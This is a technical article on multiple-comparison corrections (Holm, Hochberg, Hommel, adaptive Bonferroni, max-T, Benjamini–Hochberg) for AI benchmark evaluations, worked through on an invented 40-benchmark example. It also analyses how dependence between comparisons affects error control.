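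Beyond this class, the theory for two-sided tests is incomplete. The inequality holds for any two correlated normal test statistics, and *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) proves it for three at the 5% level. No one has yet proved it for larger families with arbitrary correlations.

With k true nulls, the Simes test's false-alarm probability is at most α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) under any dependence, or about 0.18 for k = 20 and α = 0.05 (computed). Hemerik considers the Simes inequality a very mild assumption and writes that dependence structures that violate it are hard to find.

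### Hochberg and Hommel

Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value and works down until one meets its threshold. It then rejects that comparison and all those with smaller p-values. It can therefore reject a comparison at which Holm would stop, if a larger p-value meets its threshold. In the invented family, no p-value beyond the tenth meets its threshold, so Hochberg also rejects 10.

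*A shortcut for Hommel's procedure in linearithmic time* (Meijer, Krebs and colleagues, 2017) derives both Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures from closed testing. Closed testing tests every possible subset of the family for whether all its nulls could be true. It rejects an individual null only if it rejects every subset containing that null. This controls the FWER because one of the subsets is the set of all true nulls. Rejecting any true null requires rejecting that set, which happens with probability at most α.

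Closed testing gives Holm's procedure if each subset is tested with Bonferroni's test, and Hommel's if each is tested with the Simes test. Hochberg's procedure is a quicker version of Hommel's that sometimes misses rejections. In an example from Meijer and colleagues with p-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, Hommel's procedure rejects the first two hypotheses and Hochberg's rejects none.

A family of 40 comparisons has about a trillion subsets, but we don't need to test them all. Let h be the size of the largest subset that the Simes test does not reject. Hommel showed that closed testing rejects a comparison exactly when p ≤ α/h. To find h, we only need to check the subset with the largest p-values at each size, since that is the hardest to reject.

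In the invented family, the 30 largest p-values begin with 0.0018 and 0.0019. The first is above its threshold of 0.05/30 = 0.00167, but the second is below 2 × 0.05/30 = 0.0033, so the Simes test rejects this subset. It also rejects every larger subset formed this way. The 29 largest p-values begin with 0.0019, 0.004 and 0.009, all above their thresholds of 0.0017, 0.0034 and 0.0052. The remaining 26 are also above theirs, so the test does not reject this subset, and h = 29. Hommel therefore rejects p-values up to 0.05/29 = 0.00172, which again gives 10 rejections.

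The procedures compare as follows on the invented family (computed):

| Procedure | Required of the true nulls' dependence | Divisor for the 11th p-value | Comparisons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Nothing | 40 | 8 |
| Holm | Nothing | 30 | 10 |
| Hochberg | Simes inequality | 30 | 10 |
| Hommel | Simes inequality | 29 | 10 |
| Adaptive Bonferroni, λ = 0.5 | Independence | 26 | 12 |

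The p-value of 0.0018 would pass with a divisor of 27 or less, and 0.0019 with 26 or less. The procedures disagree only about those two comparisons, except that plain Bonferroni also misses 0.0014 and 0.0016.

Hommel's calculation does provide some information about them. Since h is 29, at most 29 of the 40 comparisons are true nulls, with 95% confidence, so at least 11 differences are real. Hommel's method can identify only ten of them. The eleventh is among the other 30 comparisons, and those with p-values of 0.0018 and 0.0019 are the obvious candidates, but the test cannot determine which one it is. The difference between how many are shown to be real and how many are identified can be much larger. In Hemerik's data on 4,088 genes, Hommel's method identifies 54 and shows that at least 104 are real.

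Hommel's procedure is slightly awkward in the same way as adaptive Bonferroni, because whether one benchmark comparison passes can depend on the p-value of another that fails. With p-values of 0.018, 0.027 and 1, h is 2 and the first comparison passes at 0.025. If the second p-value rises to 0.035, h becomes 3 and nothing passes. This calculation follows the construction in *A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (2014).

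An analyst who doubts that the Simes inequality holds can use a robust variant of Hommel's procedure, which divides each Simes threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and is valid under any dependence. In the invented family, this variant rejects 5 comparisons (computed), fewer than plain Bonferroni. Holm is also valid under any dependence and rejects 10.

### An upper bound in place of an estimate

Hommel's h and the plug-in estimate both replace m0, the number of true nulls, in the divisor, but h is an upper confidence bound on m0. With probability at least 1 − α, the Simes test does not reject the set of true nulls, and in that case h is at least m0. For Holm, the corresponding bound is the number of comparisons not rejected, which is 30 here.

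The plug-in estimate of 26 is a point estimate and can easily fall below m0. Hemerik, Solari and Goeman (2022) show in *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* that, with λ = 0.5, the estimate without the added 1 is an upper bound on m0 with 50% confidence. This holds if the p-values of the true nulls are independent and uniform, or if they come from one-sided z-tests with any correlation. Adding 1 raises the confidence, but not to 95%. With 20 independent true nulls and no p-value above 0.5 from a real difference, the estimate still falls below 20 in about 25% of cases (computed).

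Low estimates of the number of true nulls do not break adaptive Bonferroni's guarantee when the true nulls are independent, but under dependence they may occur together with small p-values from true nulls.

There is a general repair that works even if the two coincide. Choose a β smaller than α, and find an upper bound U on the number of true nulls that falls below m0 with probability at most β. Then reject every comparison with

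p ≤ (α − β)/U.

If U is at least m0, the threshold is at most (α − β)/m0. A false claim therefore requires one of two events: either U is below m0, or some true null has a p-value at or below (α − β)/m0. The first has probability at most β. The second has probability at most m0 × (α − β)/m0 = α − β, by the union bound. Adding them gives

FWER ≤ β + (α − β) = α.

This holds under any dependence for which the bound on m0 is valid. In particular, U may depend on the p-values in any way.

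Using an upper bound on the number of true nulls reduces power, partly because the bound is higher than an estimate and partly because β is subtracted from the error allowance. Twelve p-values above 0.5 give a plug-in estimate of 26 true nulls. If the p-values of the true nulls are independent and uniform, the same twelve give an upper bound of 34 with 95% confidence and 39 with 99% (computed). For β = 0.01, the threshold would be 0.04/39 = 0.00103, which is stricter than Bonferroni's, and 8 comparisons would pass. Hommel's h is a better bound, but at the 1% level it is 34, and only 8 comparisons would pass the resulting threshold of 0.04/34 = 0.00118.

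Hommel's own procedure does not need to split α between the bound and the tests. If the Simes test does not reject the set of true nulls, then h is at least m0 and every true null has a p-value above α/m0, so the same event makes both the bound and the tests valid. This is why Hommel's procedure rejects 10 comparisons, while the general repair, using the same kind of bound, rejects 8.

To do better than Bonferroni, the repair needs a bound showing that more than a fraction β/α of the comparisons are real differences. For β = 0.01 and α = 0.05, that is a fifth of the family. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, in *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses for multiple testing*, describe one of the more powerful ways to get such a bound. Their method was designed for data such as gene measurements from two groups of patients:

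1. Shuffle the group labels many times, recomputing all the p-values after each shuffle. The shuffling breaks any link between group and measurement but keeps the correlations among the measurements.
2. From the shuffled p-values, construct a curve that bounds how many true nulls have p-values at or below each value γ. The bound must hold for all γ at once with the chosen confidence.
3. At each γ, subtract the curve from the actual number of p-values at or below γ. The largest difference is a lower bound on the number of real differences, and m minus that number is an upper bound on m0.

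In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 were real differences, this lower bound averaged 86 when the tests were independent and 72 when some were strongly correlated. It almost never exceeded the true count of 100. The plug-in method without the added 1 estimated an average of 99 real differences under independence and 152 under correlation, where its standard deviation was 169. In both settings, it overestimated the true count about half the time.

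Even this bound would seldom make the repaired threshold more lenient than Bonferroni's. Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied it to three cancer studies. At the 1% level, they found that at least 245 of 2,000 genes were related to colon cancer, 126 of 5,408 to the outcome of breast cancer, and 811 of 3,571 to the type of leukaemia. With β = 0.01, the repaired threshold would be stricter than Bonferroni's in the first two studies and only about 3% more lenient in the third (computed).

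Their method also requires all m measurements for each observation, as when the same answers are scored on several metrics, so a table of p-values is not enough. Forty benchmarks with different items do not meet this requirement.

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses a bound of this kind. It describes how to count the datasets on which one algorithm truly outperforms another, with at most an α chance of overstating the count. When the datasets may be dependent, it recommends a version based on Bonferroni. That version's count equals the number of comparisons Holm rejects, which would be 10 for the invented family.

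### Corrections in AI evaluations

The advice to correct for multiple comparisons is old in machine learning. As Mandujano Reyes recounts, Demšar showed in 2006 that uncorrected pairwise tests can produce unstable rankings of classifiers. Demšar recommended first testing whether the classifiers differ at all, then comparing pairs with a correction.

Many papers don't test for statistical significance at all, so they have nothing to correct. *Tacet* (2026) cites a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues of 180 experimental papers in computational linguistics, of which only 63 checked significance and 36 used a correct test. It also cites Marie and colleagues, who read 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. The yearly share that tested significance never exceeded 65% and fell sharply after 2016.

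More recent figures are mixed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined a sample of preprints from 2024 to 2026 that use a language model as a judge to compare systems. About 46% of the eligible papers reported a measure of uncertainty, and about 20% reported replication. A language model classified the papers, and hand checks agreed with it about 88% of the time. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 studies of SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic training examples for rare classes. Of these, 27 used a corrected procedure. Another 19 ran only uncorrected pairwise tests, although they compared the proposed method with a median of six competitors.

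Holm is a common choice among evaluations that correct for multiple comparisons. Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, compared all 28 pairs of eight systems on four benchmarks under two training conditions. They applied Holm separately to each of the eight combinations of benchmark and training condition, so each family of 28 comparisons had its own 5% allowance. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, used Holm for 36 correlations between benchmark scores. Some guides for practitioners do not mention Holm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), for example, recommends Bonferroni and a method that controls the FDR as sufficient for almost all cases.

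When Mandujano Reyes compared six models on MMLU-Pro, the same three differences were significant under Holm and Bonferroni. In a second analysis, which used a statistical model with question and subject effects, only two were significant under Bonferroni. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes took this as a sign of how fragile a borderline ranking can be. Holm would have found the third difference significant, because its threshold after two rejections is 0.05/13, or 0.0038 (computed).

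The choice of procedure matters more for the three MMLU gaps that were not significant in Chandrahas's analysis, which applied Holm to all 36 pairs. Their p-values are about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, and the other 33 are all below 0.001 (computed from the published accuracies). Holm tests these three gaps last and stops at the first, because 0.017 is just above 0.05/3 = 0.0167. Hochberg starts from the largest p-value and rejects all 36 null hypotheses because 0.029 is below 0.05. Hommel also rejects all 36. With λ = 0.5, no p-values are above the cut-off, so adaptive Bonferroni would use a threshold of 0.025, which makes the first gap significant and leaves the second borderline.

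Hochberg is easier to justify here than it may seem, because only the true nulls have to satisfy the Simes inequality. If the 33 gaps with tiny p-values are real, there are at most three true nulls, and the 2026 result for three two-sided tests applies to them, as long as the test statistics are close to normal. An analyst would still have had to choose Hochberg before seeing that Holm fell short.

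A literature search found no AI evaluation that uses adaptive Bonferroni. The closest use is in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025), where the task is to determine which texts a model was trained on. Some of its baselines estimate the null proportion, but they control a rate of false identifications instead of the FWER. Outside AI, *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* (2015) uses adaptive Bonferroni to identify findings that hold in each of two studies, and claims FWER control only under independence.

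## The case for modelling the dependence or changing the error rate

Holm's and Hommel's procedures use only the p-values. An analyst who ran the evaluation also has every model's score on every item and can use those scores to estimate the dependence between comparisons. Some statisticians would therefore use that estimate to set the significance threshold. Others object to the FWER itself and would control the FDR or a similar rate instead.

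### The max-T method

Suppose a laboratory compares 40 models with one baseline on the same items, a layout known as a shared baseline. If the items happen to suit the baseline badly, all 40 models look better than they are. False claims then tend to come in clusters, so fewer tables contain any, and Bonferroni's FWER falls below 5%. The max-T method, which Westfall and Young published in 1993, finds how much more lenient the threshold can be. With bootstrap resampling, it works as follows:

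1. Compute the z-score of each comparison.
2. Draw items at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until the draw is as large as the benchmark. Use the same draw for every model.
3. Recompute each gap from the draw, subtract the gap in the original data, and divide by the standard error. The subtraction removes any real difference and leaves only noise.
4. Record the largest of these values, ignoring sign.
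5. Repeat thousands of times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.
6. Declare a difference real if its original z-score, ignoring sign, exceeds the threshold.

A false claim occurs only if a true null's z-score exceeds the threshold, and the largest noise value among all the comparisons exceeds it only about 5% of the time. Using the same draw of items for every model preserves the dependence between comparisons, which drawing items separately for each comparison would remove.

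The gain can be large. If all the models' scores are equally variable and equally correlated, two gaps measured against the same baseline have a correlation of 0.5. For 40 such comparisons, the max-T threshold is a z-score of about 3.08, while Bonferroni's is 3.23 (both computed for normal z-scores). The max-T threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.0021, equivalent to dividing 0.05 by 24 instead of 40. If the invented p-values had come from this layout, max-T would reject 12, as many as adaptive Bonferroni, without estimating the number of true nulls.

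But the invented family compares one model with one baseline on 40 benchmarks. If the benchmarks share no items, the noise from drawing items is independent across them, and max-T gains almost nothing over Bonferroni. Its p-value threshold is 0.00128 instead of 0.00125, and it rejects the same 8 comparisons (computed).

### The step-down version of Romano and Wolf

Romano and Wolf (2007), in *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing*, describe a stepwise version. After the first round, it removes the comparisons declared real and finds the 95th percentile of the maximum over those that remain. A maximum over fewer comparisons tends to be smaller, so the threshold falls and more differences may pass. The procedure stops when a round adds no new differences. In the invented family with independent benchmarks, this raises the count from 8 to 10, the same as Holm (computed).

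The proof of error control is the same as for Holm, except that the max-T threshold for the true nulls alone replaces α/m0. The probability that no true null's z-score exceeds this threshold is about 95%.

Westfall and Young's version also requires subset pivotality, which means that the test statistics of the true nulls have the same joint distribution whether or not the other differences are real. Romano and Wolf avoid this condition by resampling the data as they are, real differences included, and then subtracting the observed gaps. They use the same set of resamples at every step.

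Hemerik's *Multiple Testing* illustrates the benefit when tests are strongly dependent. On the data with 4,088 genes, step-down max-T rejected 74 hypotheses, while Holm rejected 53. However, max-T needs the underlying measurements, so a reader with only a published table of p-values cannot apply it.

### Resampling with few items

Romano and Wolf prove that the FWER approaches or falls below the chosen level as the sample grows. But with few items, bootstrap draws can misrepresent the noise. If a model and its baseline disagree on only two of 40 items, about 13% of draws omit both (computed), and in those draws the gap appears to have no noise.

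Permutation methods can control the FWER exactly in small samples. They rearrange the data in ways that would make no difference if the nulls were true, for instance by swapping two models' scores on some items. When few arrangements are possible, however, the p-values can't be very small. *Language Unalignability* (2026) tested 16 comparisons on translation between Yami and Chinese, each based on differences for nine models. Flipping the signs of nine differences gives only 512 arrangements, so no two-sided p-value can be below 2/512, or 0.0039. Holm multiplies the smallest of 16 p-values by 16, which gives at least 0.0625, so no result could have been significant at 5%. The paper reports estimates and intervals instead.

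Max-T would have removed this obstacle. If the analyst flips the signs for all 16 comparisons together and compares each result with the largest of the 16, the smallest possible corrected p-value is again 0.0039 (computed). The test would still have had little power to detect small differences, because it would have used only nine models.

### The evalstats comparison

The most direct evidence on which correction suits AI evaluations comes from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that analyses small evaluations and corrects for bias in language models used as judges. To choose the package's defaults, Arawjo simulated 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, scored on the same items. Testing all pairs gives families of 3 to 190 comparisons. The scores were right-or-wrong, continuous between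 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. The simulations used 15 to 1,000 items, but the advice is mainly for evaluations with fewer than 100.

Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling the p-values: no correction, Bonferroni, Holm, Hochberg, Shaffer, Benjamini–Hochberg, Friedman–Nemenyi, max-T, Romano–Wolf, Westfall–Young and another joint bootstrap. None of them estimates the number of true nulls, so the study provides no evidence for or against adaptive Bonferroni.

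Shaffer's procedure is a version of Holm's that uses logical relations among the hypotheses to lower the divisor. If models A and B truly differ, model C cannot be equal to both. Once Holm has rejected one of the three pairs, at most one true null can remain, so Shaffer divides by 1 where Holm would divide by 2. The divisor drops only when the comparisons constrain one another. A tie on one benchmark does not imply a tie or a difference on another, so for one model and one baseline compared on 40 benchmarks, Shaffer's procedure is identical to Holm's.

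The table gives some of Arawjo's results, averaged over sample sizes and numbers of conditions. Power here is the probability of finding the best condition significantly different from every other condition.

| Correction | FWER, right-or-wrong scores | Power, right-or-wrong scores | FWER, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
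| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

For p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf with at least 30 items and Shaffer with fewer. On real benchmark data with only 10 items, Romano–Wolf's FWER was 7.8%. Shaffer also suits an analyst who wants to correct the p-values of ordinary pairwise tests, since Romano–Wolf replaces them with its own. With right-or-wrong scores, Romano–Wolf's error rate can be too high if any condition has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, as when a model gets 57 of 60 items right. In that case, Arawjo recommends Shaffer for every comparison. Westfall–Young's FWER reached 6.9% in simulations with 50 right-or-wrong items, and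 it took about 40 times as long as Romano–Wolf.

The recommendation to model the dependence is stronger than the figures justify. Romano–Wolf gained about two percentage points of power over Bonferroni, but Shaffer gained as much using only the logical relations between the hypotheses, and had a lower error rate. On real right-or-wrong data with three or five models, Shaffer had slightly more power than Romano–Wolf, 15.1% against 14.3%. Scoring conditions on the same items should favour a method that exploits dependence.

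The error rates also come from simulations with no real differences. Every claimed difference is then false, so even one claim makes the false share 100%, and the FDR equals the FWER. That is why Benjamini–Hochberg appears to control the FWER in the table. It does not when some differences are real, and Arawjo includes it only for reference.

For confidence intervals that should all contain their true gaps at once, Arawjo instead recommends the Šidák correction when there are fewer than 100 items. It sets each interval's confidence level at 0.95^(1/m), which is 99.87% for 40 comparisons. Its average coverage was at least 95% for every score type and sample size, and its lowest coverage in any setting was 89.7%. Max-T intervals failed on some right-or-wrong data, and in the worst setting only about 3% of the sets of intervals contained all the true gaps. Šidák was not among the eleven p-value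 corrections, so this recommendation does not extend to p-values.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

Romano and Wolf argue that, with many tests, FWER control becomes so strict that it is unlikely to detect any individual real difference. Blanchard and Roquain add that it can force researchers to collect much more data. A developer who wants to know where a new model has improved may prefer a list of 15 benchmarks with perhaps one mistake to a list of 8 with probably none.

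The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), published in 1995, controls the FDR. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. If every null hypothesis with a p-value up to t is rejected, the true nulls contribute at most mt false rejections on average. Dividing mt by the total number of rejections estimates the share that are false, and BH uses the largest threshold t at which this estimate is at most α.

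In the invented family, the 15th-smallest p-value is 0.015. A threshold at that value would admit about 40 × 0.015 = 0.6 false claims among 15, or 4%. At the 16th p-value, 0.03, the estimated share of false claims is 7.5%, and it stays above 5% for the rest. BH therefore rejects the null hypothesis in 15 comparisons.

Like Bonferroni, BH is stricter than it needs to be when some nulls are false. Its FDR is at most α × m0/m, which is 2.5% if α is 5% and half the comparisons are true nulls. Plug-in BH replaces m with the estimate of true nulls that adaptive Bonferroni uses, which is 26 here. The estimated share of rejections that are false is then 26 × 0.03/16, or 4.9%, at the 16th p-value and 6.9% at the 17th, so plug-in BH rejects 16.

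BH controls the FDR if the p-values are independent. It also does so under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a small p-value from a true null makes other small p-values more likely. A version that works under any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.28 for 40 comparisons. This version rejects 12 nulls in the invented family (computed).

The proof that Blanchard and Roquain present for the plug-in version assumes that all the p-values are independent, whereas the proof for adaptive Bonferroni assumes this only of the true nulls. They also work out an extreme case in which every comparison is a true null and all the p-values are identical. With 40 comparisons and λ = 0.5, the FDR of plug-in BH is then 50% (computed from their formula). Half the time the shared p-value is at or below 0.5, so no p-values lie above the cut-off, the estimate of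 true nulls drops to 2, and the threshold becomes so lenient that every comparison is declared significant. With λ = 0.05 the FDR is 5%, which helps explain why they prefer that cut-off when p-values may be dependent.

AI researchers regularly use BH. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) chose it over Bonferroni for exploratory work because it is less conservative. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) treated all 166 of its tests as one family, and BH rejected 77 null hypotheses, with p-values up to 0.0228. Bonferroni's threshold would have been 0.0003. The paper notes that the result does not identify which of the 77 rejections might be false, and argues that positive dependence is plausible because tests within a training run share items and a starting model.

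The effect of the choice of correction depends on the size of the gap between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Under Bonferroni, gaps of up to 2 points remained unresolved, the number of unresolved gaps between 2 and 5 points rose from four to six out of ten, and 16 of 17 gaps between 5 and 15 points remained significant. Under BH, every significant gap above 5 points remained significant.

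*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) gives a less favourable example. It planted known effects in data for auditing language models and tried several corrections. BH found more of the planted effects than Bonferroni or Holm, but a much larger share of its findings were false.

### What a reader may conclude

Suppose a report stars each benchmark win that is significant after correction. If the procedure controls the FWER at 5%, a reader can be 95% confident that every starred win is real. The same confidence covers any subset of the starred wins the reader picks, such as those on coding benchmarks, because a subset cannot contain a false win if the full list has none.

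Controlling the FDR at 5% means that few starred wins are false on average over many such tables. A single table can be much worse, and up to one table in ten could have at least half its stars wrong.

The FDR guarantee also does not apply to a selection from the starred results. Obvious wins make BH more lenient towards doubtful ones, so the errors may be concentrated among the doubtful ones. If the developer in the invented example added 25 easy benchmarks with p-values near zero, the p-value of 0.03 would become significant under BH, even though that benchmark's result had not changed (computed). The same 25 benchmarks would make Bonferroni stricter but leave adaptive Bonferroni's threshold unchanged, since they add nothing to the count of p-values above 0.5. A reader who cares about one particular win therefore needs FWER control.

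One intermediate guarantee limits the probability of k or more false claims, which Romano and Wolf call the k-FWER. The simplest procedure rejects p-values up to kα/m and is valid under any dependence. With k = 2, the threshold for the invented family is 0.0025, and the procedure rejects the same 12 comparisons as adaptive Bonferroni. The reader can then conclude with 95% confidence that at most one of the 12 claims is false, without assuming that the true nulls are independent.

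The results for the invented family are as follows (computed):

| Procedure | What it limits to 5% | Comparisons declared real |
|---|---|---|
| Max-T, independent benchmarks | Chance of any false claim | 8 |
| Romano–Wolf, independent benchmarks | Chance of any false claim | 10 |
| Adaptive Bonferroni, λ = 0.5 | Chance of any false claim | 12 |
| k-FWER with k = 2 | Chance of two or more false claims | 12 |
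| BH for any dependence | Expected share of false claims | 12 |
| BH | Expected share of false claims | 15 |
| Plug-in BH, λ = 0.5 | Expected share of false claims | 16 |

### Leaderboards that people check repeatedly

All these procedures assume that the analyst computes the p-values once, on a number of items fixed in advance. People often check a leaderboard while results are still arriving, and each look is another chance for a false claim. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and looked at the results 200 times (*Rank Confidence Sequences*, 2026). Existing methods for inferring the models' ranks, with a nominal error rate of 5%, made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

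Their own method limits to 5% the probability of ever making a false statement about any model's rank, however often the analyst checks the results. For each ordered pair of models, it tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets on every item that the first will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. The method combines these wealths across pairs through closed testing and allows any dependence between the models' scores on an item. The analyst must fix the set of models in advance and, on a fixed benchmark, present the items in random order.

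*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls the FWER over all pairs of models and all repeated runs of a benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the method determined which model was better in 41 of 45 pairs after two runs. Its guarantee requires independent runs, and runs with different random seeds may not be independent if they share a cache. The guarantee also covers only average performance on the benchmark's own questions.

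## Whether the null p-values move together

The guarantee for adaptive Bonferroni assumes that the p-values of the true nulls are independent. Benchmark comparisons often share a source of randomness, such as a baseline's answers, a set of items or a training run. If the shared element happens to favour the new models, many true nulls get small p-values at once. Fewer of them then exceed λ, so the plug-in estimate of the number of true nulls falls and the threshold rises. The procedure is therefore most lenient when true nulls are most likely to have tiny p-values.

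Plain Bonferroni has no such feedback, because its threshold depends only on the size of the family.

In an artificial example, dependence among the null p-values gives adaptive Bonferroni an FWER of 50% (computed), while plain Bonferroni's is at most 5%. The example has 20 true nulls, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, and every real difference has a p-value near zero. With probability 0.5, all 20 null p-values lie above 0.5, and none of them passes. Otherwise, all 20 lie below 0.5, one in each of 20 equal slices of width 0.025, assigned to the comparisons at random. Each null p-value on its own is uniform, as it should be for a true null. But in the second case the count above 0.5 is zero, so the threshold is 0.025, and the p-value in the lowest slice always passes.

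Dependence between the p-values changes the spread of the plug-in estimate but not its average. The average depends on the expected number of p-values above λ, which is the sum of their separate probabilities of exceeding λ, however the p-values are related. For 40 true nulls and λ = 0.5, the calculated standard deviation of the estimate is 6.3 if the comparisons are independent, and 23.7 if they are one-sided tests whose z-scores all have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

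### What is random in an evaluation

To find out whether the true nulls depend on one another, ask what would change if someone repeated the evaluation.

Suppose a laboratory compares one model with one baseline on 40 benchmarks that share no items, and its claim is about these two models. Repeating the study would keep both models fixed and draw new items, and perhaps new answers to them, separately for each benchmark. The 40 p-values are therefore independent, and the proof applies.

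The strong correlation between benchmark scores does not contradict this. It is a correlation across models, in that models that do well on one mathematics benchmark usually do well on another. A real gap on one benchmark therefore makes a real gap on the other more likely, so the correlation affects which nulls are true. It does not mean that an unlucky draw of items on the first benchmark comes with an unlucky draw on the second.

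The null p-values are no longer independent if the claim is about a training recipe, for example that a new mixture of training data improves results. Another run of the same recipe with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model. If the laboratory's one run came out unusually strong, its gaps are too large on many benchmarks at once. Averaging scores over several runs reduces this noise, but the benchmarks still share it because every run is tested on all of them.

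With a shared baseline, every gap contains the baseline's noise. If all the scores have independent noise of equal variance, the baseline's noise makes up half the variance of each gap, which gives the correlation of 0.5 used in the max-T example. The correlation is higher if the models resemble one another more than they resemble the baseline. Suppose the item scores of 40 fine-tuned versions of one model correlate at 0.8 with one another and at 0.5 with those of an outside baseline, and all the scores have equal variance. The correlation between two gaps is then (0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

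When an evaluation compares all pairs of models, the score differences for two pairs that share a model have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which score is subtracted from which. The differences for pairs with no model in common are uncorrelated if the models' scores are all equally correlated. With 10 models there are 45 pairs, and each shares a model with 16 of the other 44.

Comparing several models with one baseline on several benchmarks produces block-dependent p-values. With eight models and five benchmarks, the eight p-values from each benchmark form a dependent block because the comparisons share a baseline and a set of items. The five blocks are independent of each other if the models are fixed, because each benchmark has different items.

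Benchmarks may share items. If two benchmarks of equal size share half their items, the score gaps between the same two models on them have a correlation of about 0.5. Translations have a similar effect, because a model that gets a question right in one language will often get it right in another, so one set of questions in ten languages gives ten dependent comparisons.

*Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction* (2026) summarises the dependence among true nulls in a single number. For z-scores, it is the square root of the sum of all squared correlations, including each comparison's correlation of 1 with itself, divided by the number of true nulls. It gives the following values if every comparison is a true null (computed):

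| Layout | Example | Dependence | As the family grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of models, separate benchmarks | 40 benchmarks | 0.16 | Falls to 0 |
| Partly translated benchmarks | 10 languages with correlation 0.5, 30 separate benchmarks | 0.20 | Falls to 0 if the new benchmarks are separate |
| Grid | 8 models on 5 benchmarks | 0.26 | Falls to 0 if benchmarks are added |
| All pairs of models | 10 models, 45 pairs | 0.33 | Falls to 0 |
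| Shared baseline | 40 models on 1 benchmark | 0.52 | Falls only to 0.5 |

The shared baseline stands out in the last column. In the other layouts, a larger family contains more independent information about how many nulls are true. Comparing more models with a shared baseline adds little such information, because the same baseline noise enters every new gap.

### Forty models against one baseline

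Suppose that 40 models are exactly as good as their shared baseline, and that each test is one-sided, asking only whether the model is better. With a correlation of 0.5, the z-score of model i is

zᵢ = √0.5 · U + √0.5 · Eᵢ.

Here U is the baseline's bad luck with the items, Eᵢ is the noise of model i, and all are independent standard normal variables. The comparisons are independent given U, so we can find the chance of a false claim for each value of U and then average over U.

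With λ = 0.5, a p-value is above the cut-off when its z-score is negative, which happens when Eᵢ is below −U. The probability is Φ(−U), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The expected count above the cut-off is therefore 40Φ(−U). If we set the count at this mean, the threshold is 0.025/(40Φ(−U) + 1). The results are as follows (computed):

| Baseline's bad luck U | Expected p-values above 0.5 | Adaptive threshold | Chance of a false claim, adaptive | Chance of a false claim, plain Bonferroni |
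|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33.7 | 0.0007 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0012 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.0034 | 9% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.0068 | 61% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0131 | Above 99% | 37% |

Bad luck raises the error rate of both procedures. Plain Bonferroni's threshold stays at 0.00125, but the adaptive threshold is ten times as high when U = 2, and a false claim is then almost certain.

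To average over U, let z(U) be the z-score whose one-sided p-value equals the threshold, and φ the standard normal density. Then

FWER ≈ ∫ [1 − Φ(√2 · z(U) − U)^40] φ(U) dU,

which is about 0.09. Letting the count vary around its mean changes this only slightly. About two thirds of the total comes from evaluations in which U is at least 1.5, although these are only 7% of all evaluations. For plain Bonferroni, the same calculation with a fixed threshold gives 0.029.

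The error rate does not keep rising with the correlation. If the correlation is 1, all 40 p-values are equal. When the common value is above 0.5, nothing passes. When it is at or below 0.5, the count is zero and the threshold is 0.025, so the procedure makes a false claim only if the common value is at or below 0.025. The FWER is exactly 0.025, half the intended level. The danger lies between the extremes (computed):

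| Correlation between gaps | FWER, adaptive with λ = 0.5 | FWER, plain Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% |

If the baseline does badly by chance and the correlation is high but below 1, nearly all of the 40 p-values fall below 0.5, and there is still enough separate noise for one to fall much lower than the rest. At a correlation of 1 there is no separate noise, so none can fall lower than the rest.

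Correlation is less of a problem for two-sided tests, which most evaluation reports use. At a correlation of 0.5, their FWER is about 6% (computed the same way). A two-sided p-value is above 0.5 when the z-score is within about 0.67 of zero, so it takes a larger shift in the z-scores to leave few p-values above 0.5. At U = 1.5, about 11 of the 40 p-values are still expected to be above 0.5, compared with fewer than three for one-sided tests.

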